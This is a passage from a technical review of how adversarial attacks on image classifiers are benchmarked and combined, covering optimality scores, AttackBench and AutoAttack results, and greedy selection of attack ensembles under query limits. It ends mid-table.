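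An analyst needs the distances for each image to work out how much combining two attacks would gain, because the published means or curves are not enough. To match results across separate runs, AttackBench labels every image with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. The developer of a new attack then only has to run that attack and submit the distances. The benchmark compares each distance with the stored minimum for the same image, so nobody has to rerun the older attacks.

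The Pareto Ensemble Attack is useful for an adversary who must pick one attack for a given budget. Sheatsley and colleagues also let the budget include computing time, which they multiply by a weight between 0 and 2 and add to the size of the perturbation. The ensemble, which they describe as an upper bound on attack performance, is an upper bound for any single attack in the pool, but the example shows that combining attacks image by image can do better. The per-sample minimum does not account for computing time. Reaching a mean of 0.475 requires running both attacks, and choosing which attacks to run under a query limit is a separate problem.

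### Scoring one attack against the pool

The optimality score compares one attack's robustness curve with that of the per-sample minimum. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. This is the same as the largest per-sample minimum among the test images, here 0.8. In the form given by Scionis and colleagues,

score of a = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area of a) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area of the per-sample minimum),

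where ρ(0) is the accuracy on unperturbed images and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that finds no errors up to ε₀. Such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the per-sample minimum on every image scores 1.

In the example, ρ(0) is 1, so the product is 0.8. Stopping the area at 0.8 has the effect of counting any larger distance as 0.8:

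- Area of A: (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8)/4 = 0.575
- Area of B: (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.625
- Area of the per-sample minimum: 0.475

A therefore scores 0.225/0.325 = 0.69, and B scores 0.175/0.325 = 0.54.

This reverses the ranking by mean, which put B ahead. A's mean is high because it returned 0.9 for image 2 and 1.2 for image 4. The cut-off counts both as 0.8, which lowers A's total by 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged.

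The score is easier to interpret image by image. Each image that the model initially classifies correctly contributes ε₀ minus the distance the attack returns, or zero if that distance is larger than ε₀. The contributions are 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 0 for attack A, a total of 0.9, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for attack B, a total of 0.7. For the per-sample minimum, they are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, a total of 1.3. Dividing 0.9 and 0.7 by 1.3 gives the two attacks' scores.

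Image 4 contributes nothing to any of these totals. It sets ε₀, but A could have failed on it and still scored 0.69. More generally, images with small minimum distances can contribute the most, and a failure lowers the score no more than returning ε₀ does. An attack can therefore score well while failing on the hardest images, so its success rate is worth checking too.

Adding a single image can also change the ranking. Suppose the test set had a fifth image for which both attacks return a distance of 1.2. Then the cut-off ε₀ rises to 1.2, and none of A's distances exceeds it any more. A still scores 0.69, but B now scores 0.79, although the two attacks did equally well on the added image.

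An attack's score also depends on the other attacks in the pool. If the four-image example gains a third attack that returns 0.6 on image 4 and does worse than A and B on the other images, ε₀ falls to 0.6, A's score rises to 0.71, and B's drops to 0.29, even though A and B have not changed. A new attack can never raise the per-sample minimum, but it can raise or lower the scores of the attacks already in the pool, so scores computed with different pools are not directly comparable.

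Cinà and colleagues, who introduced the score, print the first term as ρ(ε₀)·ε₀ but describe ρ as the clean accuracy. If ρ(ε₀) meant the height of the combined curve at ε₀, the term would be zero by definition, A would score 0.575/0.475 = 1.21, and a worse attack would score even higher. Using the clean accuracy keeps the score between 0 and 1, as they intend. They rank attacks across several models by averaging each attack's scores over the models.

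### Earlier uses

The per-sample minimum is several years older than the optimality score. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used it in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* to test ABS, a digit classifier that has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. Because each attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, they ran many attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image and classifier. They assigned a distance of 0 to images that were already misclassified and a distance of infinity to failed attacks, then reported the median.

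Combining the attacks image by image helped only moderately in these tests. For ABS, the median ℓ2 distance was 2.3 with all attacks combined and 2.4 with the best single attack. Under ℓ∞, accuracy at a budget of 0.3 fell from 13% with the best single attack to 8% with all of them.

A varied pool of attacks mattered much more, because the best attack differed from model to model. On a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.4. The gradient-based attacks got no lower than 3.4. But on a version of ABS that first turns every pixel black or white, the Boundary Attack's median was 6.0, while a version of DeepFool with numerically estimated gradients reached 1.4. A study that used only one of these attacks would have badly overestimated the robustness of one of the two models.

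Three of the paper's four authors also helped to organise the Adversarial Vision Challenge, which adopted the same measure. Brendel and colleagues planned to take the smallest ℓ2 distance that any of the five best attacks reached on each image, then score the model by the median of these distances. If an attack failed to produce an adversarial image, the organisers would substitute a uniform grey one. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also reports a worst-case median, using the attack with the smallest distance for each sample. Taking the minimum for each sample before the median can give a lower value than the median of any single attack. In the four-image example, the medians are 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B, but the median of the per-sample minimum is 0.45.

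### AutoAttack

The best-known attack ensemble applies the same idea at a fixed budget. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four members:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one untargeted run.
- APGD with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The targeted version of FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients, in one run of 5,000 queries.

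Each run of the three gradient-based attacks takes 100 steps. An image counts as broken if at least one of the four attacks finds an adversarial example within the budget ε, which means that the smallest distance found by any attack is at most ε. For A and B at a budget of 0.5, this rule gives 25%, the same as the per-sample minimum.

AutoAttack gives one point on a combined curve. FAB is its only minimum-norm attack, and all that matters about the distance FAB returns is whether it is above or below ε.

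A fixed-budget ensemble can save computation, however, by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks did not break. Croce and colleagues describe AutoAttack as working this way. In the example at a budget of 0.5, A breaks images 1 and 3, so B only has to run on images 2 and 4. A minimum-norm ensemble has to run both attacks on all four images, because even after A has returned 0.2 for image 1, B might still find an error at 0.1.

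Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining diverse attacks. Some attacks fail badly on particular models, and attacks that lower a model's accuracy by similar amounts may succeed on different images. The second effect is sometimes tiny. In their CIFAR-10 results for one defence, accuracy was 59.54% under the best single attack and 59.53% under all four combined, a difference of one image in 10,000.

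Another defence shows both effects. Its accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under targeted APGD, 79.28% under FAB and 20.44% under Square Attack. FAB did not lower accuracy at all, since the model also scored 79.28% without any attack. Combining the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%, nearly two points below Square Attack alone. Croce and colleagues later ran Square Attack on the same model with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. The combined result of 18.50% was therefore a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but at least two and a half times the true value.

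## How much do the attacks disagree in benchmark tests?

Combining attacks is only worth the computation if their results differ on real models. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks on equal terms. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and from the attack designers' code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models, using the full test set of 10,000 images. They ran only 35 on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images and leaving out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10.

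Each implementation could use at most 2,000 queries per image. All kept their default settings except Carlini–Wagner, whose default search over penalty weights is far too long for this limit, so Cinà and colleagues shortened it. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark gives it only the correct class and a zero gradient, so its code keeps running but makes no further progress.

The 102 implementations cover fewer distinct attacks. The 42 for ℓ2, for example, cover only 15. All the implementations in the pool ran untargeted except one version of APGD, which targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the closest result. Targeted runs can reach a nearby class that an untargeted search misses, but the pool has none for FAB or Carlini–Wagner.

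### The leaders under each norm

AttackBench gives optimality scores as percentages, so 100 means an attack matched the per-sample minimum on every image. The table lists the three best attacks for each norm, with scores averaged over the models of each dataset.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | sigma-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | sigma-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, APGD (targeted) 94.8 |
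| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, APGD (targeted) 92.2 | DDN 98.6, APGD (targeted) 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD (targeted) 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | APGD (targeted) 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

VFGA is a fast ℓ0 attack that stops early, and BIM is essentially PGD without the random start. Cinà and colleagues' 2025 AAAI paper has the same leading attacks and scores as the extended version online, but only the extended version breaks the CIFAR-10 scores down by model.

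The top attacks score close to each other, except under ℓ0. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five are within about two points of each other. Fixed-budget attacks do as well as minimum-norm attacks, even though the search over budgets splits their queries among ten runs. The ImageNet scores are mostly higher, but they come from a smaller pool, so they don't show that the attacks get closer to the true distances there.

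Nearly all the high-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step size, and no first-place attack uses a fixed step size. Both patterns fit the problems with tiny gradients and coarse steps described earlier. But the attacks also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which feature is responsible.

Some of the benchmark's authors also helped design attacks that do well in it, including sigma-zero, DDN and FMN. The benchmark is public, so other researchers can check the results.

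### How the ranking changes with the model

The averages conceal large differences between models. The five CIFAR-10 models are:

- an undefended network
- a certified network, whose training aims at robustness that a verifier can prove
- a confidence-calibrated network, which combines adversarial training with a method meant to help against unfamiliar attacks
- a k-winners-take-all network, whose unusual activation function masks its gradients
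- an adversarially trained network that also uses data augmentation

This table gives the best single attack on each model, with its score.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | sigma-zero 97.2 | ALMA and FMN 97 | ALMA and APGD (targeted) 98.9 | APGD (targeted) 99.5 |
| Certified | sigma-zero 99.3 | PDPGD 91 | DDN 88.7 | APGD 97.8 |
| Confidence-calibrated | sigma-zero 99.2 | FMN 94 | DDN 98.0 | APGD 99.0 |
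| k-winners-take-all | sigma-zero 96.7 | APGD (targeted) 93 | APGD 95.8 | APGD 95.8 |
| Adversarially trained | sigma-zero 99.8 | APGD (both versions) and PDPGD 97 | ALMA 98.4 | APGD (targeted) 99.8 |

Under ℓ2, no attack leads on more than two of the five models. DDN and APGD tie on average at 92.9 but are weak on different models. On the certified model, DDN scores 88.7 and APGD 81.1. On the k-winners-take-all model, APGD, in its designers' version, scores 92.8 and DDN 83.2. On the other three models, they are within 1.5 points of each other. Although their averages are equal, choosing the wrong one for a particular model can lower the score by almost ten points.

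ALMA varies much more. It scores 98.9 on the undefended model and 98.4 on the adversarially trained one, at the top on both, but 62.5 on the confidence-calibrated model and 37.6 on the k-winners-take-all model. FAB scores only 1.2 on k-winners-take-all but between 95 and 98 on the other three. Testing only the undefended and adversarially trained models would not have revealed these failures.

Under ℓ1, PDPGD has the best average but is the sole leader only on the certified model. It never scores below 90, while FMN ranges from 75 to 97 and targeted APGD from 68 to 97. An analyst who can run only one attack on an unfamiliar model may prefer that consistency to an attack that ranks first on some other model.

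The certified model's low ℓ2 score of 88.7 means even the best attack missed much of what others in the pool found. This model misclassifies 61% of the test images without any attack, so its scores reflect how the attacks perform on the remaining 3,900 or so.

The main exception to this variation is ℓ0. Sigma-zero comes first on all five CIFAR-10 models and scores at least 96.7 on each, while the runner-up is between 4 and 21 points behind. On ImageNet its average is 99.8. Adding the rest of the pool to sigma-zero would have improved the results very little. But the ℓ0 pool has only six implementations of five attacks, compared with 42 implementations for ℓ2, so a score near 100 is weaker evidence that the distances are close to the true minimum. Even in this small pool, sigma-zero scores below 100 on every model, so on some images one of the other four attacks found a smaller change.

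### What a score below 100 means

A score below 100 proves that on at least one image another attack in the pool returned a smaller distance. It doesn't reveal how many such images there are, or how large the differences were. To see why, it helps to rewrite the score in terms of the excess, which is the amount by which an attack's distance exceeds the per-sample minimum d*:

1 − score = (sum of the excesses) / (sum of ε₀ − d*)

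Both sums run over the images that the model classifies correctly before any attack. As before, ε₀ is the largest per-sample minimum, and any distance longer than ε₀ counts as ε₀.

Suppose there are 1,000 such images, with an average minimum of 0.5 and an ε₀ of 2.5. The denominator is then 1,000 × 2.0 = 2,000, and an attack scores 98 if its excesses add up to 40. One attack could reach this total without ever matching the pool's best result, by returning a distance about 0.04 too large on every image, an average overestimate of 8%. Another could match the best result on 980 images (98%) and find nothing on 20 typical ones, each of which adds 2.0 to its total.

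As in the four-image example, one extra hard image can also raise a score. If its minimum distance is 10 and the first attack finds that distance, the denominator grows to 9,500 and the attack's score rises from 98 to 99.6, although its distances on the original images are still 8% too large. An attack can therefore score high while noticeably overestimating minimum distances, especially on models with a few very robust images.

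Scores, like means and curves, don't show how much combining two attacks would help. On the adversarially trained model, DDN scores 96.6 and APGD 96.0 under ℓ2. With these scores, adding APGD to DDN might gain nothing, or the two together might match the whole pool. Cinà and colleagues don't report how many images each attack won on, or by how much, but both could be calculated from the stored distances.

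The success rate can't fill this gap because it ignores distance. On the confidence-calibrated model, one ℓ∞ implementation of Carlini–Wagner found an error on every image but still scored 0.6. Almost all of its errors must have been much farther from the original images than those other attacks found.

### Failed runs that score above 50

Some scores in the extended version can't be right. The TorchAttacks implementation of APGD stopped after one forward pass on all five CIFAR-10 models, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. One forward pass can only identify images that the model already gets wrong. An attack that breaks no other images should score 0 by definition, but these runs scored from 56.1 to 70.9. The same library's version of FAB crashes under ℓ1, and its success rates there are also no higher than the models' ordinary error rates, yet it scores between 54 and 61.

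The crash and the early stop are faults in the library. When Cinà and colleagues repeated the ℓ∞ test with one image at a time instead of batches of 128, the same APGD code ran normally and scored about 98.5, among the highest results. These faults don't explain why a run that found nothing received more than half the maximum score, and neither does the paper.

The numbers suggest a fault in how the benchmark calculates the area under the curve. A robustness curve should fall in steps, one for each image that the attack breaks. Suppose the software instead joins the points with straight lines. A run that breaks nothing supplies only two points, the ordinary accuracy at budget 0 and zero accuracy at infinity, which the software cuts off at ε₀. The line between them encloses a triangle with half the area of the full rectangle. The failed run would then score

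½ / (1 − r), where r is the average minimum distance divided by ε₀.

This is always at least 0.5, and all fifteen failed runs described above score higher. If the average minimum is a quarter of ε₀, the result is 0.67, close to the 66.2 on the undefended model under ℓ2.

The same explanation fits another odd result. On the undefended model under ℓ∞, the failed APGD run scored 66, while another library's version of BB, a boundary attack, broke about 5% of the images and scored only 0.5. Breaking more images should never lower a score. If BB's errors lay beyond ε₀, though, a straight line from the start of the curve to the first of them would be almost level, and the area under it would fill nearly the whole rectangle.

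If this is the cause, it hardly affects attacks that succeed on every image, as most of the leading attacks do, because their curves reach zero without the extra line. VFGA is an exception. Its success rate on ImageNet is only 63.6%, so its score of 71.2 there is probably too high.

The faulty scores can also be used to estimate r, but only if the straight-line explanation is correct. On the undefended model under ℓ2, a score of 66.2 implies that ε₀ is about 4.1 times the average minimum, so the average gap is about 3.1 times that minimum. The best single attack scored 98.9, losing 1.1% of the gap, so its distances were on average about 3% larger than the per-sample minimum. The next table repeats this estimate for the best attack on each model.

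| Model | Best ℓ2 score | Estimated average excess | Best ℓ∞ score | Estimated average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9 | 3% | 99.5 | 2% |
| Certified | 88.7 | 59% | 97.8 | 12% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 98.0 | 8% | 99.0 | 4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95.8 | 34% | 95.8 | 33% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.4 | 4% | 99.8 | 1% |

On the undefended and adversarially trained models, an analyst who happened to choose the best attack would overestimate the average distance by only a few percent compared with running the whole pool. On the certified and k-winners-take-all models, the overestimate could be a third or more. Even a score of 95.8 on the k-winners-take-all model may correspond to distances about a third too large. These are averages, so a few bad images could account for much of the excess.

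Both versions of the paper and the AttackBench website report 815 experiments, but the implementation and model counts give only 650. Running 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models makes 510, and running 35 on four ImageNet models makes 140. The one-image-at-a-time test probably accounts for the other 165, although the paper doesn't say so. That test reran ℓ∞ implementations on CIFAR-10 models, and rerunning all 33 on all five models would take exactly 165 runs.

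### 576 attacks on seven datasets

AttackBench tests complete attacks on photographs. Sheatsley and colleagues assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and tested them on more kinds of data. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), plus four datasets that describe each example with only 41 to 58 numbers: one of phishing websites, two of network traffic and one of malware. For each dataset, they compared ordinary models with models they had trained on adversarial examples from PGD. Every attack ran for 1,000 iterations in each of ten trials.

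None of the 576 attacks tested gave the lowest accuracy at every budget. So none returned the smallest distance on every image either, because an attack that did would have given the lowest accuracy at every budget.

To compare the attacks anyway, they ranked each one by the area between its accuracy curve and the lower envelope of all the curves. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the rankings were in different settings. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

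When Sheatsley and colleagues varied how much computing time counted towards the budget, the attack rankings within each norm stayed fairly similar. They hardly changed under ℓ∞ and diverged gradually under ℓ2 as time counted for more. Under ℓ0, the rankings changed clearly once time counted at all. Rankings for different norms had little in common, especially those for ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Similarly, in AttackBench, PDPGD ranks first under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scores only 39.3 under ℓ0.

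The rankings also depended on the kind of data. Under ℓ∞, the ranking on MNIST was almost the same as on Fashion-MNIST, and the rankings on the two network-traffic datasets were nearly identical. The CIFAR-10 ranking did not carry over to any other dataset under any norm, so a new attack that does best on MNIST may not do best on CIFAR-10. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of CIFAR-10's inputs, which have 3,072 values compared with 784 for the next largest. With only one dataset of that size, they can't rule out other causes, such as colour or the difficulty of the task.

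Adversarial training changed the rankings most. On MNIST under ℓ2, with computing time ignored, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained model. The leading ℓ2 attacks in AttackBench show no comparable drop. ALMA, DDN and both versions of APGD all score at least 96 on both the undefended and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

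Part of the difference may come from the use of ranks. When hundreds of attacks perform similarly, a small change in performance can move an attack hundreds of places. Sheatsley and colleagues note that the ℓ2 attacks on MNIST lay close together. AttackBench also compares a few attacks that their designers had already refined, whereas many of the 576 attacks are untried combinations.

Which attack looks best also depends on the measure. For each norm, Sheatsley and colleagues compared the budgets that 192 attacks needed to push accuracy on MNIST below 1%. Under ℓ2, the best new combination needed half the budget of their version of Carlini–Wagner, which ranked 69th. Under ℓ∞, the best new combination needed 8% less than the best known attack, a version of APGD.

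By this measure, their versions of DeepFool and FAB ranked only 136th and 137th under ℓ2, because they never got accuracy below 1%. Yet both cut accuracy steeply at budgets close to zero. They worked very well on most images and failed on a few, like the hypothetical attack above that matched the pool on 980 images out of 1,000. A ranking based on the last 1% of images puts such an attack near the bottom, while one based on the area under the curve can put it near the top.

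The modular design also let Sheatsley and colleagues test individual parts. They made 1,690 comparisons between pairs of alternatives, such as two losses or two optimisers, under a range of conditions. The tanh substitution from the Carlini–Wagner attack did worse in all 86 of the statistically significant comparisons that involved it. Random restarts helped in 51 of 83, but they were a poor choice under ℓ0, where the initial noise uses up most of the budget.

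The effect of the loss function depended on the model. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat the difference of logits ratio in 96% of the paired tests, 45 percentage points more often than on ordinary models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models were also trained with cross-entropy. Most parts of the attacks were less sensitive to the model, and only 334 of the 1,690 comparisons shifted by ten percentage points or more between ordinary and robust models.

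## Which attacks should be combined when computation is limited?

None of the attacks in AttackBench matched the per-sample minimum on every image, and Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks. But running a whole pool of attacks takes a lot of computation. Under ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues use six attack algorithms, one of them with two different losses. Each can run untargeted or towards any of nine wrong classes, and most can also restart from five random points. This makes about 95 runs of up to 1,000 queries each, or up to about 95,000 queries per image. They ask how much of the pool's result an analyst can get with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

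### The allocation problem

Let q_a be the number of queries per image that run a receives, and let Q be the total limit. The problem is to

maximise the ensemble's average optimality score, subject to: the q_a add up to at most Q, and no q_a exceeds 1,000.

A run with q_a = 0 is left out of the ensemble. The reference for the score is the whole pool with every run at 1,000 queries, and the average is over a set of training models.

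Two further rules limit the choice. A restart can receive queries only if the ordinary run of the same algorithm also receives some. And a run targeted at one wrong class can't receive more queries than a run targeted at a more likely wrong class.

Scionis and colleagues first ran the whole pool on 1,000 images for each of 17 training models and recorded the best distance every 10 queries. They could then score an allocation without running more attacks, by looking up the distance each run had reached by its limit and keeping the smallest for each image. The initial runs took about 1.6 billion queries under ℓ2 alone. The limit Q doesn't include these queries, but other analysts can use the published ensembles without repeating them.

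Even with stored distances, there are far too many allocations to try them all, so Scionis and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts with no queries. At each step it considers raising one run to any higher multiple of 100 queries, and makes the change with the largest

gain = (score after − score before) / (queries added).

The algorithm stops when no change within the query limit improves the score. It never reduces the number of queries assigned to a run, so the 12,000-query ensemble contains the 8,000-query one, which contains the 4,000-query one. An analyst can therefore start with the 4,000-query ensemble and later continue the same runs.

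### A minimum-norm version of APGD

APGD did well in AttackBench even though it had to search over perturbation budgets. Scionis and colleagues wrote a version, APGDmin, that searches for a small perturbation in a single run. It keeps APGD's projected gradient steps but adjusts the budget for each image during the run.

Like FMN, APGDmin sets its first radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, then shrinks the radius after a success and grows it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. When APGDmin halves the step size at a checkpoint, it resumes from the best adversarial example rather than the point with the highest loss. The ℓ1 version keeps the steps used in ℓ1 APGD, which change only some pixel values at a time.

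The pool contains two versions of APGDmin, one with cross-entropy as its loss and one with the difference of logits ratio. Together they receive 9,000 of the 12,000 queries under ℓ1 and 7,500 under ℓ∞.

### Why the best single attack can be left out

Scionis and colleagues include DDN, which led AttackBench's ℓ2 rankings, in their pool of attacks, but not in any of their three ℓ2 ensembles. The table lists the queries per image allotted to each group of runs.

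| ℓ2 runs | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, ordinary run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ALMA, targeted | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| PDGD, ordinary run | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| PDGD, restarts | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| PDGD, targeted | 0 | 2,200 | 2,500 |
| APGDmin (logits ratio), ordinary run | 400 | 700 | 700 |
| APGDmin (logits ratio), restarts | 700 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| APGDmin (cross-entropy), ordinary run | 500 | 600 | 600 |
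| APGDmin (cross-entropy), restarts | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| APGDmin (cross-entropy), targeted | 0 | 0 | 200 |

An ensemble needs attacks that do well on different images, and an attack can be good on average without being the best on any image. In this example, three attacks are run on five images that the model classifies correctly. On the fifth image, all three return a distance of 1.0, which sets the cut-off ε₀ and adds nothing to the score. The next table gives the other distances and each attack's total contribution, calculated by subtracting each distance from 1.0 and adding the results.

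| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Contribution | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 400 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 400 |

X is the best single attack, but Y and Z together beat it on all four images. The greedy algorithm starts with Y, which gains 0.45 per 100 queries, compared with 0.35 for Z and 0.22 for X. After Y is selected, Z would add 0.8 (0.20 per 100 queries) by improving images 3 and 4, while X would add 0.6 (0.06 per 100 queries). The algorithm therefore selects Z, after which X adds nothing. The ensemble of Y and Z reaches the pool's full contribution of 2.6 with 800 queries, fewer than X needs alone.

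If all three attacks used the same number of queries, the greedy algorithm would choose X first, because it always starts with the best single attack when query counts are equal. So complementarity alone can't explain why DDN is missing. Either DDN wasn't the best single attack in this pool, or other runs gained more per query early on. The first is possible because AttackBench used other models and didn't include APGDmin.

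The second explanation is also plausible. Scionis and colleagues ran every attack for 500 steps and took the earlier distances from the same run. DDN takes its finest steps only at the end of a run, so its distances after 200 or 400 queries may still be coarse. By the time DDN finds small distances, runs that used fewer queries may already have matched them on most images. DDN also has no random restarts, so the pool contains fewer variants of it. The paper doesn't discuss DDN's absence, so we can't tell which of these reasons explains it.

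Reading short-run results off a longer run also affects FMN, which gets only 100 to 200 queries per run under ℓ0 and ℓ1. Those queries cover the first 50 to 100 steps of a run whose step sizes were meant for 500 steps. A short run with its own faster schedule might do better, but the pool doesn't include one.

### Restarts and targeted runs

Most of the query budget goes to repeated runs of a few algorithms. When the budget is 12,000 queries, the ordinary runs get between 15% and 28% of it.

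| Norm | Algorithms | Ordinary runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | sigma-zero, PDPGD, FMN | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin, PDPGD, FMN | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD, ALMA, APGDmin | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin, PDPGD, FMN | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

Targeted runs are almost absent under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which may be partly due to the rule about their order. A run targeting the most likely wrong class often repeats what the untargeted run has already done, so it adds little, but the algorithm has to spend computation on it before it can try the less likely classes.

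### Diminishing returns

Suppose that the list of runs is fixed, and so is the length of each one. For run a and image x, let c_a(x) be ε₀ minus the returned distance, or zero if the distance exceeds ε₀. The total contribution of a set of runs S is

f(S) = the sum over all images x of the largest c_a(x) among the runs a in S,

with f = 0 for the empty set. Dividing f(S) by the value for the whole pool gives the optimality score.

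This is a facility-location function. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) describes it in terms of customers who each use the open facility that gives them the most value. Here the images are the customers and the runs are the facilities, so adding a run helps only the images for which it does better than every run already chosen.

It follows that each run adds less, or at most the same, when the ensemble is larger. Let T contain all the runs in S and possibly more. Adding a new run b to T improves image x by

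max(c_b(x) − best in T, 0) ≤ max(c_b(x) − best in S, 0),

because the best contribution in T is at least as large as the best in S. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives this inequality for facility location in general. Summing over images, and averaging over models, preserves it. Functions with this property are called submodular.

The property doesn't hold within a single attack's run. An attack that finds its first error after 150 queries contributes nothing at 100 queries and perhaps a lot at 200. The greedy algorithm of Scionis and colleagues avoids getting stuck there because it can increase an attack's queries directly from 0 to 200, or to any other multiple of 100 up to 1,000.

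### What the greedy choice guarantees

If all runs take the same amount of computation, the greedy ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best contribution possible with the same number of runs. To see why, suppose the best ensemble has k runs. Adding all of them to the current greedy ensemble would at least close the gap to the best contribution. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it or more, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap, and this fraction is always below 1/e.

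With k = 2, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the optimum. In the example with X, Y and Z at equal cost, it takes X and then either of the others, for a contribution of 2.4. The best pair, Y and Z, gives 2.6, so the greedy result is 92% of the optimum.

Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021) point out in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* that choosing by gain per query has no such guarantee when runs use different numbers of queries. Suppose the limit is 1,000 queries, a short run contributes 2 for 100 queries, and a long run contributes 19 for 1,000. The greedy algorithm takes the short run because it gains 0.020 per query against 0.019. The remaining 900 queries aren't enough for the long run, so the result is about a tenth of what was possible. With an even shorter run at the same rate, that fraction could be arbitrarily close to zero.

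Taking the better of the greedy result and the best single item restores a guarantee of at least 42.7%. Kulik and colleagues prove that running the greedy method from every possible start of one or two items, and keeping the best result, restores the full 63%.

The limits in *Adversarial Frontiers* make the worst case much milder, because no run costs more than a quarter of even the smallest limit. From a bound that Kulik and colleagues restate, the greedy choice from a fixed list of runs that each cost at most 1,000 queries achieves at least

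1 − e^(−(Q − 1,000)/Q)

of the optimum. That is 53% for 4,000 queries, 58% for 8,000 and 60% for 12,000. The real problem also has the rules for restarts and targeted runs, which this bound doesn't cover. A useful restart can remain out of reach because the ordinary run adds nothing by itself. Scionis and colleagues call their algorithm heuristic and claim no guarantee.

In practice, the scores themselves give a much better bound. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) recommends bounding the optimum from the data at hand, which typically gives a far higher ratio than the worst-case theory. Here the simplest such bound is enough, since no allocation can score above 100. On the training models, the greedy ensembles average at least 97.5 at 4,000 queries and about 99 or more at 12,000, the largest limit, whatever the norm.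 A perfect allocation could therefore add no more than about one point at 12,000 queries, so the choice of pool now matters more than the choice of optimiser.

### The fixed-budget forerunner

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, already used this greedy rule at a fixed perturbation budget. Their method, AutoAE, repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per attack step. Each image contributes 1 if the attacks break it and 0 otherwise, so their objective is a special case of the function above.

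The 63% guarantee holds even though the costs are unequal, but only relative to the best ensemble that uses the same number of steps as AutoAE actually used. In the example with the short and the long run, AutoAE would stop after 100 steps. Its ensemble would be optimal for 100 steps, but the guarantee would not cover what the unused 900 steps could have achieved. The guarantee also applies only to the defence and the images used to build the ensemble.

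Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single older CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences. In 29 cases the accuracy was lower than the best known result, though in 22 of these by less than 0.1 points. DDN was also in their ℓ2 pool, and the greedy rule again left it out. The final ℓ2 ensemble consisted of APGD with two losses and a multi-targeted attack.

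### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested their ensembles on 13 held-out models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They used optimality score to compare whole curves, and also compared accuracy at the standard budgets. These were 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, and 40 for ℓ1, 3.0 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare with.

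At 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's whole curves on 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. At the standard budget, they did so on 10, 13 and 5 models, respectively. Some of these results are ties. The last two columns of the next table give the number of models on which the ensemble was better, tied or worse.

| Norm | Mean score, AutoAttack | Mean score, ensemble | Whole curve | Standard budget |
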